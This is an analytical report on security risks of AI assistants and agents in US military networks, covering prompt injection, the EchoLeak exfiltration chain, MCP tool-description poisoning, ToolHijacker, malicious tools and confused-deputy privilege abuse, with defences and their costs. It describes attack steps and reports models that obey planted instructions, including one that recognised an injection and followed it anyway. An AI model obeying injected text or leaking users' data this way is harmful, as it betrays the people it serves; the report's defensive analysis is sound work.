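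The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed half the time on ten out of a hundred tasks and never on the other ninety, the average success rate is 5% per attempt, and the formula predicts near-certain success within a hundred attempts. But an attacker who picks one task at random and keeps trying will still fail 90% of the time. A defender would gain far more from finding and closing off the ten weak tasks than from slightly lowering the average success rate.

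Attack texts also vary in how well they work, which helps attackers. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, although fewer than one in fifty of the original attempts against the Claude models had succeeded. An adversary who has found one text that works therefore has much better odds than 0.5% when reusing it on the same model.

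The same text can also reach many agents at once. If a thousand copies of one model read a planted document in a shared folder, the attack will tend to succeed or fail on all of them together. Using several developers' models, as GenAI.mil now does, gives only partial protection. In the replays, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

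The formula also leaves out the chance that an attempt will alert the defender. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that defenders can spot the early tries. Logs help only if someone reads them, and they cover only attempts on the defender's own system, while an adversary may be able to practise on a public version of the same commercial model.

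### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the developer's instructions. Reflection added a short policy stating that tool results are data and that only the user's request counts. The success rate of its test attack fell from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam and from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T. Beam's completion rate for ordinary tasks barely changed, falling 1 percentage point on one test and rising 1.7 points, or one task, on the other. But the attack never changed in response to the policy, and a quarter of attacks in *NetInjectBench* succeeded despite similar warnings. A warning is worth adding, but it is only more text in the context window, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

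Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by teaching it to rank instructions, with those from the system and the developer above the user's, and to give no authority to text that arrives through a tool. OpenAI does this partly by having GPT-Red attack the model during training while the model tries to complete legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of training, when done well, makes the model only slightly less useful. The training requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power, so a government customer can't add it to a closed commercial model. The customer has to rely on the supplier to do it, then test the model and retest it whenever the supplier changes it.

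Filters work on the text before the model reads it. Simple detectors reject any document that looks like an attack, and they tend to reject harmless ones too. DataFilter, built by Wang and colleagues, is a small language model that receives the user's request and the outside text, deletes instructions unrelated to the request, and passes on the rest. In the ferry case, it should remove the hidden line and keep the timetable. Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter cut the success rate of attacks from over 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by about 1%. With PromptArmor, a competing filter, 5.9% of attacks succeeded and usefulness fell by 4.1%.

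Wang and colleagues did not test attacks optimised by computer against the model, and they accept that the most sophisticated attacks may get through. Intelligence material would also be hard for a filter like this to handle, because an intercepted military order consists almost entirely of instructions, and an analyst who asks for a summary needs all of them. The published 1% loss comes from general tasks and may be a poor guide to the loss on such material.

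*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. This finding is the main argument for designs that remain safe even when the model follows injected instructions.

The best-known defence of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and checks where each value came from before passing it to a tool. A planted instruction can corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the plan was written before any model read the untrusted text.

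Wang and colleagues point out that such designs take real work to build and lose much of their usefulness on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. An agent under CaMeL could summarise the email with the week's tasks, but it would struggle with a request to carry them out, because it would have to plan before it knew what they were. Investigating an intrusion largely means deciding what to look at next from what has just turned up, so Army Cyber Command's agents may be a poor fit for the strictest version.

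David C recommends a simpler rule: a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. An assistant that has read a public web page would have no more access than a member of the public. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. On GenAI.mil, it would stop users from combining a web search with controlled documents in one conversation. Many users would find that a serious loss, because comparing public reporting with restricted files is an obvious use for such a tool.

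Even a strict design leaves the ferry attack possible. The planted line changes what the summary contains, but the assistant still follows its plan to search, read, summarise and display the result. Wang and colleagues note that current system-level defences are ineffective against attacks that don't alter the flow of control or data. CaMeL would stop the assistant from emailing a stranger, but the analyst could still receive a timetable with no Tuesday sailing and would notice only by opening the page.

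## How sensitive data gets out

Designs such as CaMeL aim to stop an AI assistant from sending an organisation's files to a stranger, but a network can also lose information through an AI tool when no stranger is involved. Suppose a logistics officer has a spreadsheet that lists spare aircraft engines. Its contents could reach the wrong people in four ways:

- Disclosure: the officer pastes the spreadsheet into an outside tool, such as a public chatbot, and the company that runs the tool now has a copy.
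- Exfiltration: an adversary manipulates the officer's approved assistant into moving the contents out of the network.
- Spill: a colleague without the clearance or the need to know asks the assistant about engines, and it answers from the spreadsheet.
- Inference: the assistant combines the spreadsheet with other harmless records, and the result is sensitive even though none of the records was.

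Only exfiltration requires an attack on the tool. The other losses can happen while everyone is trying to do their job, and a defence against one kind of loss may not prevent another. For example, a filter that removes injected instructions will not stop the tool from revealing sensitive data in answer to a colleague's honest question.

Security officers often use "spill" for any movement of classified data onto a system not approved to hold it, such as pasting a secret file into a public chatbot. The narrower meaning is more useful for AI tools, because an agency can simply block a public chatbot but has to repair a search tool that ignores permissions.

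### Pasting into an outside tool

The best-known government case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend US government networks. In January 2026 Politico reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Four unnamed officials said none of the files were classified, but some were marked "for official use only", meaning they were sensitive and not for public release. Three of the officials said Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after arriving in May 2025. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, blocked it for other staff at the time.

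The next day, CISA confirmed in a statement reported by Bloomberg Government's Coyer that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception to the agency's block. The accounts of the uploads, and of the security warnings they reportedly set off, still rest on Politico's sources. On 5 February Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala whether the reports were accurate, which documents were involved, and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them.

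Later that month Gottumukkala moved to another post in the parent department. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) mentions the reported uploads, a failed polygraph test and wider doubts about his qualifications, so it would be wrong to attribute the move to ChatGPT alone.

There is no public evidence that an adversary read the files. The harm in such a case is that the government no longer controls the copy. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that a commercial provider might use documents for later training, or store them temporarily where its own staff can see them. The agency had a sound rule that blocked ChatGPT for ordinary employees, but the rule failed when the agency made an exception for its most senior official.

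Other staff have reasons to want exceptions too. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who pays for Claude at home and says they can do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official did not describe taking government files home. Another official refuses to see work that staff have not run through AI at least once. If the approved tool is much worse than the one at home, this requirement will tempt some people to use the one at home for work.

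A good approved tool helps prevent disclosure. According to Military Times, OpenAI says data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. An officer who pastes an engine spreadsheet into GenAI.mil has not given it to an outside service.

The official who preferred Claude complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or connect to outside software, and that the official could not build agents on it. But staff had built over 100,000 agents by April, so the last complaint may reflect one person's access or a stricter definition of an agent. Giving the platform access to email inboxes would make it more useful and staff less tempted to use other tools. It would also let strangers send text that the assistant would read, which is how EchoLeak began.

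### Three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that an adversary can steal data through an AI tool if the tool can read private data, reads content that an outsider may have written, and can send data out. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that users should avoid combining all three.

An assistant with no email account may still leak data by displaying an image from the web, a route that is easy to overlook. To load the image, the program that shows the answer sends a request to a web address, which can contain extra text. If that text is a line from a secret file, the server's owner can read it in the server's log. A link works the same way when the user clicks it.

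EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it in January 2025, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it.
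2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something internal. Retrieval brings the email into the context window alongside the employee's own files, so private data and untrusted content now sit together.
3. Copilot follows the planted instructions and includes an image in its answer, with sensitive details written into the image's address.
4. The program displaying the answer fetches the image automatically, and the request delivers the details to the attacker.

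The researchers found a way past every safeguard Microsoft had placed along this path. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. The attacker needed no account and no access to the organisation beyond being able to email it.

Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in live use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that let a phishing email make the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. The earlier attack worked only if the user clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already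 seen in a dozen products.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers did not have to act. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached users' sensitive data. CISA's assessment from 14 June, included in the flaw's record in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists exploitation as "none". This evidence is reasonably good, though much of it comes from Microsoft, whose product had the flaw. The flaw stayed open for about four months after Microsoft learned of it, and a victim would have seen little more than a broken image.

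EchoLeak is therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done, not of actual damage. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST scored it 7.5 in its vulnerability database. Much of the gap comes from Microsoft's judgement that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond Copilot into other protected resources. That judgement seems right for a military network, since an assistant is valuable to an attacker because of the files it can open.

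Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft, but each removal has a drawback. Willison observes that suppliers usually block the route by which data leaves, as Amazon did when it stopped its business assistant from displaying links. This causes users little inconvenience, but the supplier has to find every such route. Keeping outside email away from internal files would also have stopped EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral recommend this, but accept that Copilot might then miss relevant information. Limiting the private data a tool can reach reduces how much can be stolen, but also makes the tool less helpful. Willison does not regard a filter that detects 95% of attacks as an adequate substitute for removing a condition.

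GenAI.mil clearly meets two of the conditions when a user combines controlled documents with a web search. Whether it meets the third depends on details such as whether its chat window loads images from outside addresses and where the text of its search queries is sent. A model that writes its own search queries could include a phrase from a controlled document.

Users can also combine the three conditions themselves. Willison gives the example of a connector that links AI tools to GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The connector could read problem reports that anyone can file, read private code, and propose changes that the public can see. Each function was reasonable on its own. On GenAI.mil, the person who chooses an agent's data sources in Agent Designer may not know about the three conditions.

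### How a search tool spills to colleagues

Retrieval works from an index, a searchable copy of a document store. In a common design, software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. This comparison doesn't account for who is asking, so the designers have to record who may read each passage, and the search has to discard passages that user may not read before any text enters the context window.

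Checking a user's permissions before the model reads a document is safer than letting the model read everything and instructing it not to reveal what the user may not see. With the second approach, the forbidden passage is in the context window, and only the model's training keeps it out of the answer. A cleverly worded question might be enough to extract it.

German describes a stricter arrangement in which each group of users has its own library. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who should not be reading reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology. If the analyst's library contains only documents on Iraq, and the model was never trained on documents outside it, there is nothing to retrieve in response to a question about China. Raymond runs a company that prepares documents for such libraries, and several of the other people German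 quotes sell related products. Their reasoning is sound despite these commercial interests, but separate libraries are awkward for anyone whose work requires more than one.

Permissions can also fail in ordinary ways. An index may copy the access list once and miss later changes, so an officer who left a project on Monday could still search its files on Friday. The program that builds the index normally needs to read every document, and if searches run under the same account, every user gains its access. Someone with the right clearance may also ask for a summary and save it in a shared folder, where it becomes a new document with none of the original's restrictions.

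Even a search tool that applies every permission correctly will expose sensitive files whose permissions were set wrongly. In many organisations, some sensitive folders are open to everyone because someone once chose the wrong setting, and this did no harm because nobody knew to look there. Suppose 1% of a million documents have labels that are too low. A person browsing by hand might come across a few of those 10,000 documents in a year, but a search tool checks all of them against every question and returns whichever fit best.

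Data labels would matter more if AI used them to write access rules. At a conference in June 2025, a Navy official named Voelker said he would like an AI agent to do this (FedTech, 2025). Only cafeteria staff, for instance, would be able to update the lunch menu. This would be quicker than setting permissions by hand and would remove some stale access lists, but any mistakes in the labels would carry over into the rules.

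In April 2026, according to German, GenAI.mil could not retrieve data from secure databases outside the platform. That limited how much it could leak. How retrieval is designed will matter much more as the department brings commercial models to its classified networks, where need-to-know rules are strictest.

### Why training is harder to contain

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks had already processed secret material, including to analyse targets in Iran, but had not been trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises the report, calls the change a significant leap.

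Sensitive information is easier to control when a model retrieves it than when the model is trained on it. With retrieval, a secret report stays in a store as a separate file. An administrator can change who may read it, or delete it, and the next answer will reflect the change. Training on the report makes small adjustments to the model's weights, and every other training document adjusts the same weights. No particular weight belongs to the report, so an administrator can't restrict access to the report alone or easily delete it. The surest way to remove the report is to train the model again without it.

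Any user of such a model could therefore read anything it learned. The cautious approach is to give it only to people with clearance for all of its training data, which would exclude most of the people it was meant to help. The department could instead train a separate model for each set of permissions, but it might need as many as 31 models for five compartments (2⁵ − 1) and 1,023 for ten.

It is hard to know how much a model could reveal, because where one tester fails to extract a secret, another with a better question might succeed. Models generally reproduce text that appeared many times in training much more readily than text that appeared once, so a detail from a single report might be hard to extract. But an agent's name or the location of a listening post might appear in hundreds of reports.

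Under the plan, training would take place in accredited data centres, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department also intends to test the models first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. These safeguards would do a good deal to prevent disclosure to the AI companies, but little to stop the finished model from revealing information in one cleared user's files to another cleared user who has no need to know it.

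Such training is attractive because a model that has learned from an agency's files could use its jargon and might find connections that a search would miss. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told German that the problem is a catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", and with too little it can't do its job. One compromise would be to train the model on less sensitive material that teaches vocabulary and report formats, and to supply the secrets only through retrieval. The model would lose some ability to connect facts across compartments, but compartments are supposed to prevent such connections.

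### When harmless records add up

An AI tool can stay within every access permission and still produce an answer that its user should not have. In an invented example, a squadron has twelve aircraft, and its maintenance log shows that five cannot fly until they get new fuel pumps. The supply system shows two pumps in stock and the next delivery due in ten weeks. A transport booking shows that the squadron will deploy in six weeks with ten aircraft. By combining these records, the tool can tell a user that the squadron will have at most nine aircraft able to fly when it deploys.

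A logistics clerk with access to all three records asks an assistant whether there are any problems with the pumps. Seven aircraft can fly now, and two pumps will repair two more, which makes nine. The assistant replies that the squadron will deploy one aircraft short and remain so for at least four weeks. None of the three records contained that readiness assessment, and an adversary would probably value it more than any of them. It is now in a chat window with no classification marking.

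The clerk was entitled to read every record, so checking permissions would not have helped. Under US classification rules, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. But the official has to notice the combination first, and there are a great many combinations. Aviation Week's *USAF’s Big Data Approach To Logistics And Predictive Maintenance* describes BLADE, an Air Force system that combines more than 300 sources of data. Three hundred sources can form 4,455,100 groups of three (300 × 299 × 298 ÷ 6).

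Most of these combinations reveal nothing, and until recently the work of combining records also gave some protection. Air, a software company, says that a supply officer on a US aircraft carrier used its AI agent to cut a weekly reporting task from 300 working hours to seven minutes. Air is describing its own product, and 300 hours may overstate how long the old method took. Even if the true saving is a tenth as large, combining records is no longer slow enough to discourage anyone, including a spy with a stolen login. Military Times reports that OpenAI has suggested using ChatGPT Mil, on the department's unclassified platform, to reconcile supply and maintenance information.

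Commanders need readiness assessments, and producing them quickly is a good reason to buy the tool. The inference may be wrong, because the squadron might borrow a pump from another base or take a working one from an aircraft grounded for another reason. An adversary who stole the answer would have to allow for that. A sensible precaution is to judge the sensitivity of the assistant's answer separately from that of its sources, though this requires a person or software to recognise a secret that nobody has written down before.

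### Letting AI set the labels

The classification pilot that Steve Feinberg ordered by memo in October 2026 would give AI part of that job. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions.

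An original classification decision is the first ruling that a piece of information needs protection. Hundreds of designated officials now make these rulings, and later documents that repeat the information take their classification from the original ruling. The memo's phrase does not make clear whether the reference would be a catalogue of decisions that people still make or a system that makes the decisions. An error in an AI-made ruling would pass into every document that relied on it.

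According to the memo, the pilot is worthwhile because incorrect classifications trap useful data in isolated stores. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both overprotection and underprotection. He thinks most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Faster decisions would also help allies who need the information in a joint operation.

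Wallin worries that AI could make the remaining mistakes faster and on a larger scale. If a system labelled the department's backlog of 140 million paper pages with 99.9% accuracy, it would mislabel 140,000 of them. The officials and outdated programs it replaces may well do worse, so that number alone is no reason to reject it. But unlike hundreds of officials, who make different mistakes, a single system is likely to repeat the same mistake wherever the same kind of information appears. This makes the mistake easier to correct once someone finds it, but more damaging until then.

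Faster declassification also makes it easier to infer secrets. Wallin points out that an adversary can piece together something sensitive from separately released facts. A system that judges each document alone would miss this. A system that compared each proposed release with everything already public might catch combinations that no human reviewer could. But it would need access to a great many secrets to recognise the one being pieced together, and that access would make it an attractive target.

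Some decisions may not suit automation. A presentation on declassification posted by the National Archives (2024) lists some exemptions as always needing human review, with software supplying the context. DefenseScoop asked the department which AI models the pilot would use and whether it had concerns about using them to manage sensitive information, and got no immediate answer. The choice of model matters for security as well as accuracy, because a document written by an outsider could contain text designed to make the model give it a lower label.

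### What an isolated network stops

SIPRNet and JWICS have no ordinary connection to the internet, which protects them from some of these problems, but not all. An assistant on JWICS could not load an image from an attacker's server, so EchoLeak would fail at its last step. A stranger could not email the assistant, and an analyst could not paste a top-secret file straight into public ChatGPT, as Gottumukkala reportedly did with contracting documents.

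Network isolation is a strong defence against direct exfiltration and a fairly strong one against disclosure. Protection against disclosure depends on people, who can still copy a document onto a disk, photograph a screen or retype the main points at home. Those risks existed before AI, but an assistant that condenses a thousand pages into one makes a single leaked page more valuable.

Disconnecting a network from the internet does almost nothing to prevent spill, where data reaches users inside the network who aren't cleared to see it. Everyone on JWICS has already passed the network's outer barrier, so the restrictions that matter inside are compartments and need-to-know. An AI assistant that doesn't enforce those restrictions will expose the same data with or without an internet connection. Isolation could even make spill worse if administrators relax permissions inside the network because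 outsiders can't reach it.

An AI tool can infer sensitive information even on an isolated network. A squadron clerk's AI assistant, for example, needs only the squadron's internal records to do so. Routine supply and maintenance records are often unclassified, so much of the relevant data is not on an isolated network anyway. An adversary can also use its own AI to combine published contracts, photographs and declassified documents, without entering any US network.

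Outside content still reaches the isolated networks, because their users need it. Intelligence agencies collect intercepted messages, captured files and copies of foreign websites, many of them written by the people they are watching. Allies send reports, and contractors supply manuals and software. Checks for malicious code at the transfer points may not stop an instruction planted for an AI tool, because it may look like any other sentence in a report. An adversary who expects a message to be intercepted could include instructions for the AI that will summarise it.

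Planted text on an isolated network can corrupt an answer, as in the ferry example, without sending anything out. Stealing data is harder but possible, because approved transfers also go out of the network. An analyst might ask an assistant to prepare a report for an ally from a mix of top-secret and less sensitive files. If planted text causes the assistant to include a detail that should have been withheld, and the reviewer misses it, the detail leaves in a legitimate document. Wallin raises a related concern about the classification pilot, that an adversary who fails to get information from the United States might get it from an ally with weaker security.

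This route is slow, and the adversary can't choose when the document will leave or be sure of ever seeing it. EchoLeak could have delivered data within seconds of an employee's question, but here the adversary might wait weeks for a report to an ally that contains one stolen sentence, and a human reviewer could remove the sentence first. An insider could shorten the wait. If planted text made an agent copy restricted files to a folder the insider can open, the insider could read them even without permission to see the originals.

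## Manipulated tools and borrowed privileges

When an agent copies restricted files for an insider, the insider is using the agent's access. Text planted in a document can cause this, and so can the agent's tools, because the model chooses a tool by reading the description its maker wrote and then reads whatever the tool returns.

### How an agent chooses a tool

Each tool comes with a short document that gives its name, purpose and required inputs. An agent with a handful of tools can keep all these documents in its context window. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents with large tool libraries choose a tool in two steps. A search program first compares the user's task with every document and fetches the closest few. The model then reads those and selects a tool.

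The search measures how similar two texts are, and the model relies on the maker's own description of the tool, so neither step tests whether the tool works as described. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often.

Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. Without a standard, ten agents and twenty tools could need 200 separate connectors, one for each pair. MCP reduces this to one client per agent and one server per tool, or thirty pieces of software. The client requests a list of the server's tools, adds their names and descriptions to the model's context window,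 passes the model's requests to the server and returns the results.

### Where an adversary can interfere

A tool's description can influence a model that never calls the tool, because the description enters the context window as soon as the agent connects. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted tool for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. Text in the malicious server's descriptions led the agent to expose messages it had obtained through the trusted tool, and the user received no notice.

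A tool's output can also contain instructions. This is another case of indirect prompt injection, but an adversary who owns the tool has an advantage over one who plants a line on a web page, because the owner sees each request as it arrives and can answer most of them honestly.

Adversaries can exploit tool names because agents and people both rely on them. In "squatting", an adversary publishes a malicious tool under the name of a familiar one, or a very similar name. NSA adds that agent software often cannot specify which of two tools with the same name it means, so an outsider's tool can take the place of a local one.

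A tool can also pass a review and change afterwards. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. NSA found that a server users already trust can often gain new abilities, or reach new data, without anyone having to approve the change. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no version pinning for descriptions, so it can't tie an approval to the exact text a reviewer read. An authority to operate based on a review of an agent's tools would therefore describe those tools as they were on the day of the review.

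When several agents divide up a task, one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The first might summarise an outsider's email for a second, which has access to the accounts. If the email contains a planted instruction and the summary retains it, the second agent receives that instruction from another agent in its own system.

An attack may not need a malicious tool. For example, one tool may read files and another may post messages, both working as intended. *MCPThreatHive* describes attacks that chain such tools together to extract data, much as Willison's three conditions for theft would predict.

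### What the protocol leaves to others

MCP makes authorization optional. It gives a client and server no way to agree, when they connect, on what each user's role permits. It also lets developers decide what to log, and NSA found that many log little or nothing. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, which also spread faster than their security developed. It issued the guidance as part of its duty to warn the Department of Defense, defence contractors and the owners of national security systems.

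Developers can add what the protocol omits, but many have not. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over a network, about 41% of which had no authentication. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan of a random sample of servers that found poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5% of them. The sample was too small for a precise rate, and a scanner can flag a harmless sentence as an attack. But if the true rate were about 5% and an agent were connected to twenty randomly chosen servers, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one had a poisoned description (1 − 0.95²⁰).

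A sensible administrator would choose servers for a military network carefully. The NSA advises organisations to run their own MCP servers for private data, and to keep tools for public data separate from tools that handle controlled or national security information. On SIPRNet or JWICS, an adversary could not simply publish a tool and wait for an agent to find it, but would need someone to bring the tool in or would have to corrupt one already there.

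### From choosing a bad tool to running it

With an early attack called ToolHijacker, Shi and colleagues showed that an attacker can get an agent to choose their tool without seeing the agent's model, its search program, its other tools or the wording of users' requests. The attacker writes a few likely requests, builds a mock-up of the agent and uses it to refine the tool's description. One part of the description makes the search program fetch the tool, and another gets the model to pick it.

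The attack works best with both parts. In one test against GPT-4o, the search part alone got the malicious tool fetched every time but chosen only 5% of the time. The persuasive part alone got it chosen 63% of the time, and the two together 99%. Across seven tasks on the MetaTool benchmark, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time. On a harder benchmark, whose library held 9,650 legitimate tools, it did so 85.1% of the time.

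These results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4o and the other seven models in the study are old. The researchers also placed the malicious tool in the library themselves, and they measured only whether the model chose it, not what harm followed.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli gave agents harmless requests and connected them to two MCP servers, a legitimate one that could read files and send web requests, and a malicious one. They planted a secret in a workspace file and set up a separate server to receive it if it leaked. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, running each model in 12 frameworks, the software packages that connect a model to its tools.

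The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that gave a result, but the listening server received the secret itself in only 255 runs, or 2.8%. In about half of the successes, the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing on. A real attacker's tool would have kept whatever the agent gave it, so the rate of actual theft could be well above 2.8%.

The choice of model affected the success rate of attacks far more than the choice of framework did. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 12.4% against GPT-5.5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Newer models were not always safer, as the rate for Mistral's largest model rose from 21.6% to 43.7% from one generation to the next. Among models with downloadable weights, which Army Cyber Command might consider for the agents it builds itself, the rate ranged from 3.6% for DeepSeek-R1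 and 4.1% for Google's Gemma 3 to 44.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

The lowest rates should be read with caution because all the attacks built on published techniques, which may have been in a recent model's training data, and each conversation had only one turn. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten runs, but in four of them it correctly described the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

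None of the twelve frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Pydantic AI did better than most because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the 45 attacks.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's own software said that the application running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely used framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server the user trusts. Deepset, another framework maker, expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other supplier.

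Microsoft and deepset's position is reasonable, since nobody blames an operating system when its owner knowingly installs a malicious program. But vetting works only if a tool stays the same afterwards, and MCP does not guarantee that. An agency that buys an agent built from these parts would have to find out who, if anyone, checks the tool descriptions.

Even a model that ignored every malicious tool description would still be exposed to harmful code in the tools themselves. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had AI coding models write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing passwords, deleting files and inserting false records into an agent's memory. Each tool cost between one and four US cents to produce with commercial models. The researchers then hid such code inside 5,727 real tools. They ran a sample of 130 by hand, and every tool did its advertised job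 as well as the harm. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

A tool normally sees only the part of the conversation that the agent passes to it, but it runs with the agent's access to files, which may include saved memory, document stores and passwords. The attack only requires the model to call the tool for an ordinary purpose, not to follow a planted instruction, so Claude Fable 5's 0.4% figure does not measure this risk. Hu and colleagues did not test how often people would install such a tool, and an approval process on a military network should stop many of them. If a malicious tool is installed, the damage depends on what the agent can access.

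### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its wide powers on behalf of a person who lacks them. The allied agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical scenario about an agent that handles procurement, in which each step is ordinary.

An organisation wants an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only when the agent goes into service. Over the following months, other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's decisions without checking them.

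An adversary then compromises one of the agent's minor tools. The Australian Signals Directorate does not say which, so suppose it is a currency converter. Nobody would have spent much time reviewing it, since it needs no access to contracts and could do little harm alone. But the agent calls the converter and reads its answers, and the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The adversary gets the agent to do both through carefully worded requests.

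No alert sounds, because the agent has permission for everything it does. The log accurately shows that the procurement agent used its own valid credentials to approve a payment of a kind it approves every day. An investigator would also need to know what the agent had read just before the payment, but a log that records only actions would not include that.

The tool's own permissions were therefore a poor guide to the risk. A currency converter may only have access to exchange rates, but a reviewer also has to consider what the agent using it can reach.

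In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, 25.7% of attacks of this type succeeded, slightly more than the average for all attacks. The GitHub connector that Willison described is a real case. NSA explains that users gave it blanket access to their code instead of permission for particular projects.

The same problem could arise with GenAI.mil's Agent Designer, where staff build agents and pass them to colleagues. If a shared agent runs with its builder's permissions, every clerk who received a copy of a colonel's agent would gain the colonel's access. Nobody gains any access if the agent runs with the permissions of the colleague using it.

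### Stolen identities, old checks and growing permissions

An adversary with an agent's credentials doesn't need to deceive the agent. Agents prove their identity to other software, and to each other, with secret keys or tokens that work for anyone who holds them. The agencies warn that thieves get hold of them when organisations leave the same key in place for years, share one among several agents or store it carelessly. MCP doesn't always use authorization. When it does, it relies on such tokens, and NSA notes that the protocol sets no binding rules for when they expire or how to cancel them.

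Shared keys also make it harder to respond to an attack. If eight agents use one key, investigators can't tell from the log which of them acted, and cancelling the key stops all eight.

Impersonation is especially easy where agents accept each other's messages without checking the sender. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, cites tests in which attacks on communication between agents succeeded up to 100% of the time when the systems lacked adequate safeguards. This worst-case figure is of little use for estimating the risk to systems that have them.

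Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. This makes little difference for a program that runs for two minutes, but an agent may run for weeks, during which people change jobs, projects close and administrators withdraw access. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that sorts customer support requests relies on permission decisions cached at start-up. An adversary who has compromised its scheduling component uses them to reach account functions that should need a fresh check each time, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

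Permissions also tend to grow. When an agent fails for lack of access, an administrator can fix the problem in a minute by granting more, but has less pressing reason to remove it later. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

Trust between agents multiplies the effect. Suppose ten agents can each reach three systems, with no overlap. An adversary who takes over one agent reaches three systems if the agents work separately, but may reach all thirty if each agent acts on any message from the others. This can happen even though no single agent's permissions look excessive.

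### An agent compared with a human insider

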